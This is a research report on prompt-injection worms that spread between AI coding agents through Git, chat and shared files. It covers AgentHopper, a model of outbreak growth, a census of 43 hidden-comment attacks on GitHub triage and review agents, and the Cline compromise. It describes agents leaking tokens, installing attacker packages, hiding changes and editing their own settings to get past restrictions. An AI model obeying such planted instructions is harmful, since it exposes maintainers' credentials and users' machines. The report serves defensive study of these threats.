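A developer's agent reads a poisoned file and follows its instructions to download and run the AgentHopper program. The program searches the machine for other Git repositories, inserts the same instructions into them, and uploads the changes to GitHub with the developer's access. If another developer downloads one of these repositories and their agent reads the poisoned file, the cycle repeats on their machine.

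The same text could attack GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro. It contained separate instructions for each one, so the next developer could be using any of the four. In three of them, the agent could change its own settings, and the attack used this ability to get around the product's restrictions. Rehberger considers this a common design flaw that vendors can easily fix.

AgentHopper uses prompt injection to get onto each new machine, but an ordinary program then does the copying, so the payload doesn't weaken at each hop as the chat text in ClawWorm does. To spread, AgentHopper needs a developer who can write to several repositories and other people who work on at least one of them with a vulnerable agent. It would not spread further from a developer who works alone on private projects.

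Rehberger recommends branch protection, and a passphrase on login and signing keys so that malware can't silently use a stored key to upload its changes. The passphrase protects less if the developer has already unlocked the key for the session.

As a safety measure, AgentHopper required Rehberger's approval before changing each repository, so it did not spread unattended. His demonstration is good evidence that a payload can move between different coding agents through Git, but he reports no success rates or chain lengths, so we can't use it to estimate how far one would spread.

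Vendors have fixed all the flaws that AgentHopper used. Rehberger presented it again in December 2025 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference. According to heise online's *39C3*, vendors had by then fixed many of the vulnerabilities in his talk, but the agents still readily followed malicious instructions.

### From chat channels to pull requests

AgentHopper spread through repositories, while ClawWorm and the attack by Zha and Wang spread through chat channels. No infected agent in these experiments opened a pull request on another project. The chat results would apply to pull requests only under several assumptions.

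An infected agent would need an account that can contribute to other projects, and the payload would have to make the agent use it. In a group chat, one message can reach every agent in the channel, but a pull request goes to a single project. An agent in that project would have to start without a maintainer's approval, and some projects require approval.

The payload would also need somewhere to persist. An OpenClaw agent keeps its files between sessions, so one edit to AGENTS.md can infect it until somebody cleans the file. But if a review agent edits an instruction file on a CI runner, the edit disappears with the machine unless the agent commits it and someone merges it. A pull request comment or an entry in the memory that some hosted reviewers keep would remain, but a later agent would still have to read it.

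Agents would also have to obey text in a pull request about as often as they obey messages in a chat. This is doubtful, because most of the newer models that Nakibly and Babo tested resisted instructions hidden in issues and pull requests. ClawWorm's infected agents could change their approach and try again when a target refused. A review agent may read a pull request only once, although an attacker or an infected agent could open more pull requests.

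Repositories may preserve a worm's payload better than chat does, because Git copies files exactly. A payload in a merged file would reach the next agent intact, like the skills and web pages in ClawWorm. A payload in review comments would be more like the text posted in the chat, because an agent would have to reproduce it at every hop.

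## When an outbreak would grow and when it would die out

A payload that can pass from one project to another may still infect only a few before it disappears. Whether the outbreak grows depends on the reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections that one infection causes. The outbreak dies out if R is below 1, but if R is above 1, each round of infections tends to be larger than the last until the worm runs short of projects to infect.

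### A simple model

For an agent worm, R is the product of four quantities:

R = n × a × p × q

Here n is the number of other projects the payload reaches from one infected project before someone cleans that project up, and a is the share of the projects reached where an agent reads the payload. p is the chance that the agent obeys it, and q is the chance that the agent then leaves a working copy where it will reach further projects. A project counts as infected only if an agent there reads the payload, obeys it and leaves such a copy.

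As an illustration, suppose a payload in the leap-year library reaches 200 projects that use the library. If 5% of them have an agent that reads it, that makes 10 agents. If 19% of those obey, 1.9 agents do so on average, and if half of the obedient agents leave a working copy, the library causes 0.95 new infections:

R = 200 × 0.05 × 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.95

Each new infection causes another 0.95 on average, so the expected total, including the library itself, is:

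1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R) = 1 / 0.05 = 20

If only half as many projects let an agent read the payload, R falls to 0.475 and the expected total falls by about 90%, to about 2, because every round shrinks. Conversely, if the payload reached 211 projects instead of 200, R would be slightly above 1 and the outbreak could keep growing.

Only p comes from a measurement. It is GPT-5.6 Luna's result when Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 recorded attacks, none of which tried to copy itself. With so few attacks, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 10% to 33%, which would put R between 0.5 and 1.6. If a worm reached only the four models that resisted every attack, it might not spread at all.

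The 5% is probably too high for a random group of projects. In the census by Ogenrwot and colleagues, about 2.3% of active repositories had a current agent workflow. Even if all of those agents read the payload, R would be about 0.45. However, the census leaves out vendor-hosted reviewers, which could raise the share considerably.

### Reproduction numbers from the laboratory

Two laboratory studies report estimates above one new infection per infected agent. In *AgentWorm*, a later version of their ClawWorm study, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per infected agent in each round of contacts, depending on the model. They multiplied the infection success rate for each model by an assumed five contacts per agent.

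Zhang and colleagues then projected how an infection would spread among 40,000 agents. If operators cleaned 5% of the infected agents in each round, about 95% of the population would end up infected, even with the most resistant model. If operators cleaned half, the figure would be 37% to 58%. But when the researchers assumed one contact per agent and kept the faster clean-up, the infection died out. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the number of contacts, which they did not measure.

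*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated people who each have a personal assistant with a private memory. The assistants can't message one another, but they read and write files that their users share. In simulations with 30 assistants, each one infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This average, R, fell below 1 as the uninfected assistants ran out. The attacker's server helped the attack spread by inserting a fresh copy of the malicious text into files that infected assistants sent it.

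Assistants' limited exposure to infected files restricted the spread more than their resistance to the attack did. When an uninfected assistant read a file, the file carried the attack in only 18% to 55% of cases, depending on the model. But an assistant that read an infected file adopted the attacker's goal 69% to 100% of the time.

The 69% figure is for GPT-5.6 Luna, which also carried out 19% of the replayed GitHub attacks. The researchers had refined their attack on Luna over 4,002 development jobs, so p probably depends a lot on the attacker's effort. If p were 0.69 in the example above, R would be about 3.5, but a personal assistant reading its user's files may be much more likely than a review agent to follow instructions it finds there.

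Outside the laboratory, a credential worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 compromised 796 packages in November 2025, which suggests that its R was well above 1 for a time. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the worm was ordinary malware, so its spread is not evidence of an epidemic that spreads through language models. A credential worm doesn't need an agent to read or obey anything, so a and p don't limit it.

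### What the average hides

The 19% is an average over 43 attacks, but a worm might carry just one payload. If the replayed attacks were as all-or-nothing as those in *GitInject*, about one payload in five would work almost every time against Luna and the rest never would. In the example, R would then be 5 for a payload that works and 0 for one that doesn't. The average R of 0.95 would be misleadingly reassuring, because an attacker can test payloads privately and release only one that works.

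R is also an average, so it doesn't show differences between projects. Suppose one infected project in 100 infects 95 others and the other 99 infect none. R is still 0.95 and the expected total is still 20, but 99% of outbreaks end at the first project, while the other 1% reach about 1,900 projects on average. If that one project in 100 infected 150 others instead, R would be 1.5, but more than 99% of outbreaks would still die out by chance. A long series of failed worms would therefore be weak evidence about whether the next one could spread widely.

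The simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* showed a milder version of this pattern. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections in its simulation. Clearing one assistant's memory did not end an outbreak if infected files remained in circulation.

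### Popular packages and their maintainers

Software projects are even more unevenly connected. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues analysed 676,539 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, in *Small World with High Risks* (2019). The average package could affect about 230 others that depended on it directly or indirectly. But fewer than 4% could affect ten or more, while each of the top five could affect between 134,774 and 166,086.

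Control over packages was concentrated too. Each of 391 maintainers could affect more than 10,000 packages, and 20 maintainers together could affect more than half of the registry. An attacker could also reach thousands of packages without compromising one of the most widely used. event-stream, which an attacker took over in 2018, had 5,466 dependants, and 1,165 other packages had at least as many.

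These data end in April 2018, but newer work describes a similar structure elsewhere. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026), a study of Python's package registry, notes that relatively few packages have many dependants. *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (2025) maps 20.9 million links in a registry used mainly for Java and identifies central libraries as a potential source of fragility. All these figures count packages that malicious code could reach, not projects where an agent would read it, so they give at most an upper limit for n.

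Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, showed why highly connected nodes matter so much. They studied networks in which a few nodes have vastly more links than the rest. A node with many links is more likely to catch an infection, and once infected it can pass the infection to many others. Their equations imply that an infection persists if its spreading rate, meaning the rate of infection along each link divided by the rate of clean-up, exceeds:

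average of k / average of k²

where k is a node's number of links. If every node has four links, this threshold is 4/16, or 0.25. If 99 nodes in 100 have two links and the last has 200, the average is still about four, but the threshold falls to about 0.01. In the networks that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied, the average of k² has no upper limit as the network grows, so the threshold approaches zero.

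Even when the threshold is low, an outbreak can stay small. "Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks" gives an approximate formula in which a spreading rate of 0.1 leaves about 7% of nodes in the model network infected, and half that rate leaves about 0.3%. The paper also compares the theory with records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Many disappeared within two months, but others persisted at low levels for many months, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. An agent worm might likewise survive for a long time in a small share of projects.

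In their model, a cleaned node can be reinfected, which fits a project that deletes a payload but keeps the same vulnerable agent. *Epidemic outbreaks in complex heterogeneous networks* (2002) found that uneven connections also strengthen outbreaks in a model where recovered nodes become immune, as a project might after fixing its workflow.

However, these models assume that an infection can travel both ways along a link, while code passes from a package to the projects that use it. Having 100,000 users makes a package better at spreading an infection, but doesn't by itself make it easier to infect. To infect the package, the payload has to travel back to it, for example through a user's pull request or a maintainer's stolen token. This is plausible because popular projects attract many pull requests, but their maintainers may also be more careful about what they allow agents to do. The threshold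 for agent worms is probably lower than in an evenly connected network, but there is no good reason to assume it is close to zero.

### Shared weaknesses and shared fixes

Many projects use the same few models and actions, so a payload that works on one project may work on thousands. Using a greater variety of agents would help only partly, because many of the attacks in *Trojan Horse* also worked on agents they were not designed for.

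But sharing also helps defenders, because a vendor can change a hosted reviewer for all its customers at once, or publish a corrected action that many workflows pick up automatically. Such a fix could reduce p or q across thousands of projects without each maintainer having to notice the attack.

The same automatic updates can deliver malicious code. A project can pin exact versions to avoid this, but then it also misses security fixes until someone changes the pins. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, simulated pinning and automatic updating on npm. They found that pinning direct dependencies made projects with at least 498 direct and indirect dependencies more exposed to malicious updates, because of how npm selects versions. These projects made up 26% of the GitHub repositories in their sample.

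Coordinated action worked better. When 100 carefully chosen packages pinned their dependencies, malicious updates spread nearly 30% less on average. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass their pinned versions on to the projects that use them. The study covered packages, not agents, but its results suggest that protecting a few highly connected projects could reduce n with less effort than asking every project to protect itself.

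A shared fix also has to arrive in time, and a worm could make many hops before a vendor understood the flaw. Agents reviewing another agent's pull requests typically respond within minutes, while Microsoft still had no working fix for the self-copying Word documents after 144 days. Shared software therefore probably makes a sudden, large outbreak more likely, but easier to end once the vendor has a working fix.

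### Does varying the attack help a worm?

Lemmer-Webber expected an agent worm to change its technique from one attack to the next. Security software that searches for fixed patterns, called signatures, could then miss the worm, which would give it more time to reach other projects and raise n in the model.

Variation could also raise p by making repeated attempts worthwhile. Resending the same text to the same model may produce the same refusal, but a new approach might work. If each attempt had an independent 19% chance, three attempts would succeed 47% of the time, and R in the example would rise from 0.95 to about 2.3. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports that the Toronto worm benefited in this way because its many copies could keep trying difficult targets.

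A worm that rewords itself copies less reliably. In *AgentWorm*, chat text succeeded less often per hop than malicious skills (74% against 96%). If rewording alone explains that gap, a worm that reworded itself would have to reach about 30% more projects to keep the same R.

An attacker can avoid some of this by varying the disguise and keeping the payload fixed. The attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* also restored the full text from the attacker's server at each hop, so the assistants had to preserve only the goal and a short instruction to use the server. But defenders can block the server's fixed address. A worm that varies everything leaves them nothing fixed to block, but its agents must invent a working attack at every hop, and no published experiment has shown agents doing this through pull requests.

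### What nobody has measured for pull-request agents

No published study gives R for agents that read pull requests, and most of its factors are unknown too:

| Quantity | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| n, projects reached before clean-up | Package dependencies, and the 34 of 43 recorded attacks still online when Nakibly and Babo checked again | How many projects one infected project would reach, and how soon maintainers would notice |
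| a, share whose agents read the payload | Counts of agent workflows and their access restrictions | The share among projects linked to an infected one, including those that use hosted reviewers |
| p, chance that the agent obeys | Replayed attacks and *GitInject* | The rate for instructions that copy themselves |
| q, chance of a working copy | Copying by personal assistants and by agents that write skills | How often a review or coding agent leaves a copy that reaches another project |

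The four factors may not be independent either. Maintainers who let an agent read every stranger's pull request may also give it more permissions, which would raise a and q in the same projects. Multiplying the factors' averages would then underestimate R.

Researchers could measure p and q safely by linking several throwaway repositories like those in *GitInject* and letting an infected agent open pull requests from one to the next. To estimate n and a, they would need a map of how real projects share maintainers, packages and agents, and records of how long maintainers take to remove a payload.

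## Recorded attacks on review and triage agents

Laboratory tests can't show how often strangers try to hijack AI agents, so Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub for hidden text addressed to agents. They found 2,281 examples, but only 43 were attacks, about one attack per 3.3 million posts. The researchers counted attempts and did not record whether any project's agent obeyed them.

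In February 2026, an attacker targeted Cline by putting an instruction in the visible title of an issue. This is the best-documented attack that did reach users, but it isn't among the 43 because the census covered only hidden text.

### How the census worked

Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub between 1 June and 30 September 2026, about 95 million. They added roughly 47.6 million comments and earlier posts from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. The earlier posts go back to late August 2025.

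Searching for suspicious phrases worked badly. The researchers tried 3,721 phrases on one month of posts, and 116 of the 123 candidates they checked by hand were false alarms. Many came from people discussing prompt injection or testing defences against it. They therefore looked for concealment instead, and extracted the text in HTML comments, which GitHub never displays. They then narrowed down the results in several steps:

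| Filtering step | Posts left |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Contains hidden text other than routine machine markers | 4,902,477 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna judges that the text may be an injection aimed at an agent | 34,448 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model, keeps it after a second look | 13,141 |
| The text doesn't come entirely from the project's own template | 5,251 |
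| People confirm it by hand | 2,281 |

The template check removed 60% of what the models had kept. Many projects give contributors a form with guidance hidden in HTML comments, and GitHub copies that guidance into every new post. Without the check, the researchers would have wrongly attributed the projects' text to thousands of contributors.

Manual review mattered even more for identifying attacks. Of the 1,019 remaining posts Terra had labelled as attacks, the reviewers confirmed only 32. They found another 11 among posts Terra had put in a milder category. A second reviewer then independently labelled a sample of 243 posts, including all 43 attacks. The two reviewers settled their disagreements by discussion, but the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed.

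The reviewers counted hidden text as an attack if it tried to make someone else's agent act against its owner's interests, regardless of who wrote the text. This includes traps that maintainers set for other people's agents, but not tests of their own agents.

### What people use hidden text for

Most of the hidden text was harmless:

| Use | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent leaves a note claiming a task so that other agents skip it |
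| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
| Restricting other people's agents | 345 | A template tells contributors' agents not to fill in a section meant for a person |
| Attacks | 43 | A false bug report asks a triage agent to reveal a token |

Findings of hidden text addressed to agents rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests between June and September 2026, but attacks did not clearly increase. There were 15 attacks in June, 11 of them posted by a single account, followed by 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September.

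Nakibly and Babo also searched the README files of the two million most popular repositories. They found two distinct attacks, each in both a repository and a renamed copy of it. In one, a project's lead developer had hidden an instruction for visitors' agents to buy a digital token called BETA. The other was an instruction for agents to run a long installation without asking the user for confirmation. The researchers found no attacks in 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories, so such attacks don't seem to be common in obscure new projects.

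### The 43 attacks

Nakibly and Babo list each attack with its goal and its target, which gives the following breakdown:

| What the attacker wanted | Triage agent | CI agent | Review agent | Any coding agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets, such as tokens | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| A side job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| A false verdict | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 17 | 5 | 2 | 19 | 43 |

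A CI agent here is one that runs commands as part of a project's automated checks. Triage agents were the most common specific target, probably because anyone can file an issue and the agent reads it immediately. Thirty-nine of the 43 attacks were in issues and the other four were in pull requests.

One of the most elaborate attempts to steal secrets was made in July 2026 through an apparently ordinary bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project. In a hidden note to the project's agent for finding duplicate issues, the attacker claimed that the agent was in a special maintenance mode and asked it to store a disguised copy of the repository token where a later step of the workflow might publish it.

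Some attacks sought a false verdict from the triage agent protecting a project. A note in an issue on Microsoft's agent-framework project claimed that someone had already reviewed the issue. The note also told the agent to let the issue through. Three issues on one of Microsoft's Azure projects imitated internal triage instructions to change the labels on a different pull request and hide the change.

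The side jobs were more varied. One account posted the same issue in eleven of its own repositories, asking any agent that worked on it to first star the account's repositories and follow the account, apparently to seem popular. A more worrying case involved a small game bot for the chat service Discord that turned users' feature requests into GitHub issues, which the owner had a coding agent implement. One user asked for a new command that would also secretly award that user a million points, and told the agent to hide this part during review. The attack could work without any technical flaw if the agent implemented the request as written.

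Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, a search software company. Excluding eleven identical issues from one account, the proportion is 19 of 32. Nine attacks named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently read the project's workflow files.

Both attacks on review agents sought secrets. None of the 43 attacks in the census tried to make a reviewer overlook a flaw in submitted code, although Isbarov and colleagues found that this works well in the laboratory. Attackers may not be interested in it yet, but the census could also easily have missed it because it lacked pull request descriptions for almost eight months. GH Archive stopped including them after 9 October 2025, and the researchers began collecting their own data only in June 2026.

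### Attackers or researchers

Some of the 43 may be the work of security researchers. Six sent data to services that record incoming requests, which researchers often use to prove that an attack worked. Several targeted projects whose owners pay for reports of security flaws. Google, for example, paid $1,337 for one of the demonstrations in which researchers stole credentials from vendors' agents, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

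The accounts also look established. Of the 35 attacks whose author still had an account, half came from accounts at least 2.8 years old at the time, and only two came from accounts less than a month old. Criminals might be expected to use new accounts, though some buy or steal old ones.

Nakibly and Babo excluded 11 posts that were clearly labelled or harmless tests. They kept six that used request-recording services, because these can receive real secrets and the project cannot know who is collecting them. This rule is reasonable for counting risks to a project, but researchers normally stop after proving that an attack works, so the count of 43 probably overstates how many people would be willing to release a worm.

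Maintainers rarely removed the malicious text. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unaltered, including some in issues that maintainers had closed. Closing an issue does not delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues can still read it. Eight attacks had disappeared. Seven of these were bait issues that their own author had deleted, and Microsoft's wassette was the only targeted project that had removed an attack.

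### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against the five models. Only GPT-5.6 Luna carried out any of them, eight in all (19%). In four cases, it tried to give the attacker information about the machine running the workflow or to run the attacker's commands. In the other four, it applied the labels the attacker wanted.

None of the models followed an attack once the researchers removed the HTML comments. Every attack in the census was inside an HTML comment, so the models never received the malicious instructions. The result therefore doesn't show that removing comments would help against instructions in visible text. Removing every HTML comment also removes the harmless hidden text that many projects rely on.

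The models that resisted did so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 5.5 pointed out the injection in 24 cases and Haiku 5.5 in 12, often while completing the legitimate task. Opus 5.5 never pointed one out and often returned no answer. It also returned no answer for six of the posts after the researchers had removed the hidden text, so the visible text alone was sometimes enough to prevent an answer. A maintainer might mistake a missing answer for a fault in the agent and not realise that someone had attacked the project.

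### What the census missed

The census covers only public repositories and only text that GitHub hides from readers. It leaves out instructions in visible titles and descriptions, code, commit messages, and agent instruction files. These omissions matter because GitInject's attacks worked best in instruction files. The true number of attacks must therefore be higher than 43, by an unknown amount.

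The automatic filters may also have missed some attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna, which did the first round of filtering, obeyed 19% of the attacks in the replay. For the filtering, the researchers marked the hidden text as data and told the model never to follow it. People reviewed only the posts that both models had kept, and the researchers could not check for attacks that both had discarded.

Nakibly and Babo also excluded from their census attacks on ordinary automation that involves no language model. Some workflows paste text from an issue directly into a shell command, so an attacker can run code without persuading an agent. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes one such campaign, citing *The Register*. On 1 September 2026, someone sent at least 83 posts with hidden commands to 61 public repositories, mostly within 43 minutes. The campaign produced almost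 twice as many posts as all the attacks on agents that the census found in 13 months. The security company Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases.

None of the 43 attacks is described as copying itself. The closest case is screenpipe, a project that asked every AI agent to add its promotional header to each source file the agent created or edited, even in other projects. This resembles HiddenLayer's CopyPasta attack, in which an agent spreads a false licence notice through a codebase. But Nakibly and Babo classify screenpipe's request as promotion and do not report that the header contains an instruction for the next agent to copy it. Without such an instruction, the header would stop spreading once the first agent finished its work.

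The census is weak evidence that no self-copying instruction was circulating. It did not cover source files or instruction files, and it covered comments only through GH Archive, which by August 2026 held about 2% of the issues that the researchers' own collection recorded. The first filter also discarded posts from known bot accounts. A hijacked review agent posts through the project's bot, so the filter could have removed the copies that a worm would leave.

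### Hidden notes between agents

In the largest category, with two-thirds of the findings, projects used hidden markers to coordinate their own agents. Nakibly and Babo hadn't expected this. They counted a marker only if they had evidence that the project had written it and that an AI model, or a program supporting the project's agents, would read it.

Several agents in one project may look for work in the same list of issues. Before starting on an issue, an agent claims it by posting a hidden comment with its name, the time and an identifying number. It waits eight seconds, reads the thread again, and continues only if its claim came first. In other projects, maintainers or workflows give the agents instructions in hidden text.

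This practice grew from 1.9 to 10.1 findings per million new issues and pull requests between June and September 2026. The number of projects in which the researchers saw it rose from 11 to 69. Most were small, with a median of one GitHub star. Five projects accounted for 56% of the markers.

These markers are plain text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment could look at the raw text of one and post a forgery. If the agent or program that reads the forged marker doesn't check who wrote it, the marker works as well as the project's own. For example, an outsider could claim every task so that the agents do none of them.

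One study found 47 markers in 10 projects that recorded an approval, a change that was ready to merge, or a skipped check. A forged approval could help an attacker get a malicious change into the project. In about a third of the findings, an ordinary program, not a language model, reads the marker, so only checking who wrote the marker would help, and training models to resist prompt injection would not.

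However, Nakibly and Babo didn't examine whether the projects' software makes this check, and they saw no attack that copied a real marker. The false note to Microsoft's triage agent used a format the attacker invented. Forged markers are a plausible weakness, but nobody has demonstrated it in these projects.

### Aikido's warning

Two months before the Cline compromise, the security company Aikido described the weakness behind it. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* reported that many automated workflows put text from issues, pull requests or commit messages into an agent's prompt while giving the agent powerful tools and tokens. At least five Fortune 500 companies had such workflows.

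Aikido demonstrated the attack on a private copy of Google's Gemini CLI repository, using test credentials. Instructions in an issue made the triage agent publish its secrets in that issue's text. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report. Other people later targeted the same project in four of the 43 attacks in the census, between March and August 2026.

Normally, only people with write access to a repository can start the actions that run Claude Code and Codex, but maintainers can change a setting to let anyone start them. Daelman called this setting extremely dangerous for Claude Code. In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could trigger such a workflow could almost always leak a privileged repository token.

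PromptPwnd is good evidence that exposed workflows existed at large companies, but it doesn't show how common they were. Daelman does not say how many workflows Aikido examined, and CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* reports that Aikido withheld some of its evidence while others fixed their projects. Wang and colleagues' later count of exploitable workflows is more useful for estimating a rate. Aikido tested the attack on a private copy, which makes it a laboratory demonstration, although the company called it the first confirmed real-world demonstration of its kind.

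*AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) covered the findings on 4 December. Seventeen days later, Cline added a workflow with the same weakness.

### The Cline compromise

Cline's workflow ran Claude Code whenever someone opened an issue. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, and the agent could run shell commands. Its repository token could edit issues but only read the code, so the workflow may have looked fairly safe.

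The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed that the title of each issue was inserted directly into the agent's prompt. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes an issue title with an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. The package contained the attacker's code. The agent installed it in every test on a copy of the repository.

The request worked on Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's larger models, so its success did not depend on a small, cheap model. It probably worked because it looked like an ordinary setup step. Installing a package was also the harmful request that coding agents carried out most often in *IssueTrojanBench*.

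The attacker's code could then reach Cline's release process through a cache, where GitHub stores downloaded files so that workflows don't have to fetch them each time. As Willison explains, the triage and nightly release workflows shared this cache. Code running in the triage workflow could therefore replace files that the release workflow would later load, and steal the credentials for publishing Cline. These credentials were for nightly test versions, but they could also publish the normal version.

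Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to contact Cline, without success. Someone else appears to have found his tests. Michael Bargury (2026) reports in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* that Khan's test repository had been public. On 28 January an account called glthub-actions, with a lower-case L in place of the i in "github", opened an issue on Cline's real repository. The issue's title closely followed Khan's test, and the account changed it about five minutes later. Khan noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly release workflow between 31 January and 3 February.

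Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. It also replaced its publishing credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan to say they held working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced all of them.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Apart from the version number, the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, the agent framework that ClawWorm attacked in the laboratory. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token. The Hacker News (2026) confirms that the incident did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors, which have far more users.

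The often-repeated figure of 4,000 affected machines is a count of downloads, and the number of developers' machines affected was probably lower. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads during those eight hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. One machine can download a package more than once, and an automated system may delete it after a few minutes. Microsoft, which monitors many computers, saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

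The credential theft and the unauthorised release are established, but two other links in this account are likely rather than proven. The first is that the triage agent obeyed the malicious title. Nobody has published a record of this, and Khan calls it the most obvious explanation but not a certain one. The second is who published the altered package. Bargury blames glthub-actions in his report, and thinks the person was probably a bug-bounty hunter making a point. His working notes, in mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), leave open whether somebody else had obtained the stolen token.

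### Triage or review?

The hijacked agent triaged new issues. Its workflow started when someone opened an issue, and both Cline and Khan describe its job as sorting and responding to them. The AI Incident Database also calls it an issue-triage workflow.

The confusion has several likely sources. Cline told Khan by email that it had removed its "issue/PR bot review workflows", and Bargury calls the agent an "issue reviewer" in his summary. Lemmer-Webber mentions an attack on a pull request review agent in the same sentence as the Cline compromise, though she may have meant the similar attacks by hackerbot-claw.

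Although many warnings about agent worms concentrate on code review, the attack on Cline's triage agent did not require the attacker to submit any code for review. A project that removes its review agent but keeps a triage agent with shell access would still be exposed to this attack.

### Why it was not a worm

The Cline compromise caused real but limited harm. Someone stole a publishing credential and used it to install unwanted software, OpenClaw, on other people's machines. Rizwan describes OpenClaw as legitimate software and says that the attacker took no user data. Bargury objects to the low severity rating in Cline's security advisory because whoever held the credential could have published something much worse.

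The attack did not spread by itself. People wrote the malicious issue and published the altered package. The package installed OpenClaw on Cline users' machines but, as Lemmer-Webber also noted, gave it no instructions to attack other projects. There is no sign that an affected machine infected another repository or package.

The attack lacked a program that could use what it found on those machines. Developers who install a coding agent from npm often have tokens for their own packages and repositories. If the altered package had searched for those tokens and used them to publish copies of itself, it would have been a credential worm that could spread without hijacking another agent.

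## Credential worms that plant instructions for coding agents

Unlike the altered Cline package, credential worms were already searching for tokens on the machines where they ran, and they did not need to deceive an agent.

### How a credential worm spreads

Suppose a maintainer of the leap-year library installs a package that contains such a worm. A package can run a script while npm installs it, so the worm starts before the maintainer uses any of the package's code. It searches the computer for GitHub tokens, npm publishing tokens and cloud service keys. On a CI runner, it looks for the workflow's secrets.

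Next, the worm finds out what each token can change. If the maintainer publishes four other packages, the worm downloads them, adds itself to each, and publishes new versions. It can also write itself into any repository that the maintainer's GitHub token can change. Anyone who installs one of the new versions runs the worm on a machine with different tokens, and the cycle repeats. Trent (2026) points out in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that the attacker has nothing left to do after the first infection.

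The malicious versions are hard to tell from real ones because they come from the right account. Some also have a valid provenance record, a signed statement of which project's release system built the package. Malicious Red Hat packages had such records because the attackers published the packages through Red Hat's own release workflow (Microsoft, 2026).

### From Nx to Mini Shai-Hulud

In August 2025, attackers compromised Nx, a system for building software. According to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm*, the attack compromised 2,180 GitHub accounts and exposed 7,200 repositories. The malware searched developers' machines for secrets using the Claude, Amazon Q and Gemini command-line agents already installed there. It was already running when it instructed the agents, so they helped it search but did not cause the initial infection. SafeDep describes stolen data appearing in public repositories but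 not malware copying itself, so the attack was apparently not a worm.

The first Shai-Hulud worm appeared on npm the following month. Researchers named it after the sandworms in the novel *Dune* because it spreads on its own (Heaton, 2026, *The worm you catch by opening a file*). The second wave, Shai-Hulud 2.0, compromised 796 packages in November.

In May 2026, the hacking group TeamPCP published the code of a version of the worm called Mini Shai-Hulud, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*. Other attackers could then run or modify it, so similar code is no longer good evidence that the same group is responsible. That month, a compromised maintainer account published 639 malicious versions of packages from the @antv family within an hour, according to ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?*.

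### How Miasma got in and spread

Miasma is a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud that Aikido dates to 1 June 2026. It began with the Red Hat packages, which the attackers reached through a Red Hat project's automated release system. Microsoft found 32 compromised packages, with more than 90 malicious versions in total.

On 3 June, Miasma began writing itself directly into GitHub repositories while another wave of infected packages appeared on npm. SafeDep found that Miasma infected five of the maintainer icflorescu's repositories within 49 seconds. The most popular was mantine-datatable, which web developers use to display tables. A program almost certainly made the changes, because a person could hardly have made all five that quickly.

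GitHub's logs later showed that the attack reached these projects using a token that icflorescu had created in January for GitHub's command-line program. He had replaced his tokens and rebuilt both his laptops in May, but the old token still worked because he had not revoked the broader authorisation behind it. The token gave access without his password or two-factor login. SafeDep thinks it was probably stolen weeks earlier in an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages.

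SafeDep published a list of 123 repositories that contained Miasma's files on 5 June, then checked them again six days later:

| State on 11 June | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Still infected | 86 (70%) |
| Cleaned | 21 (17%) |
| Disabled, deleted or made private | 16 (13%) |

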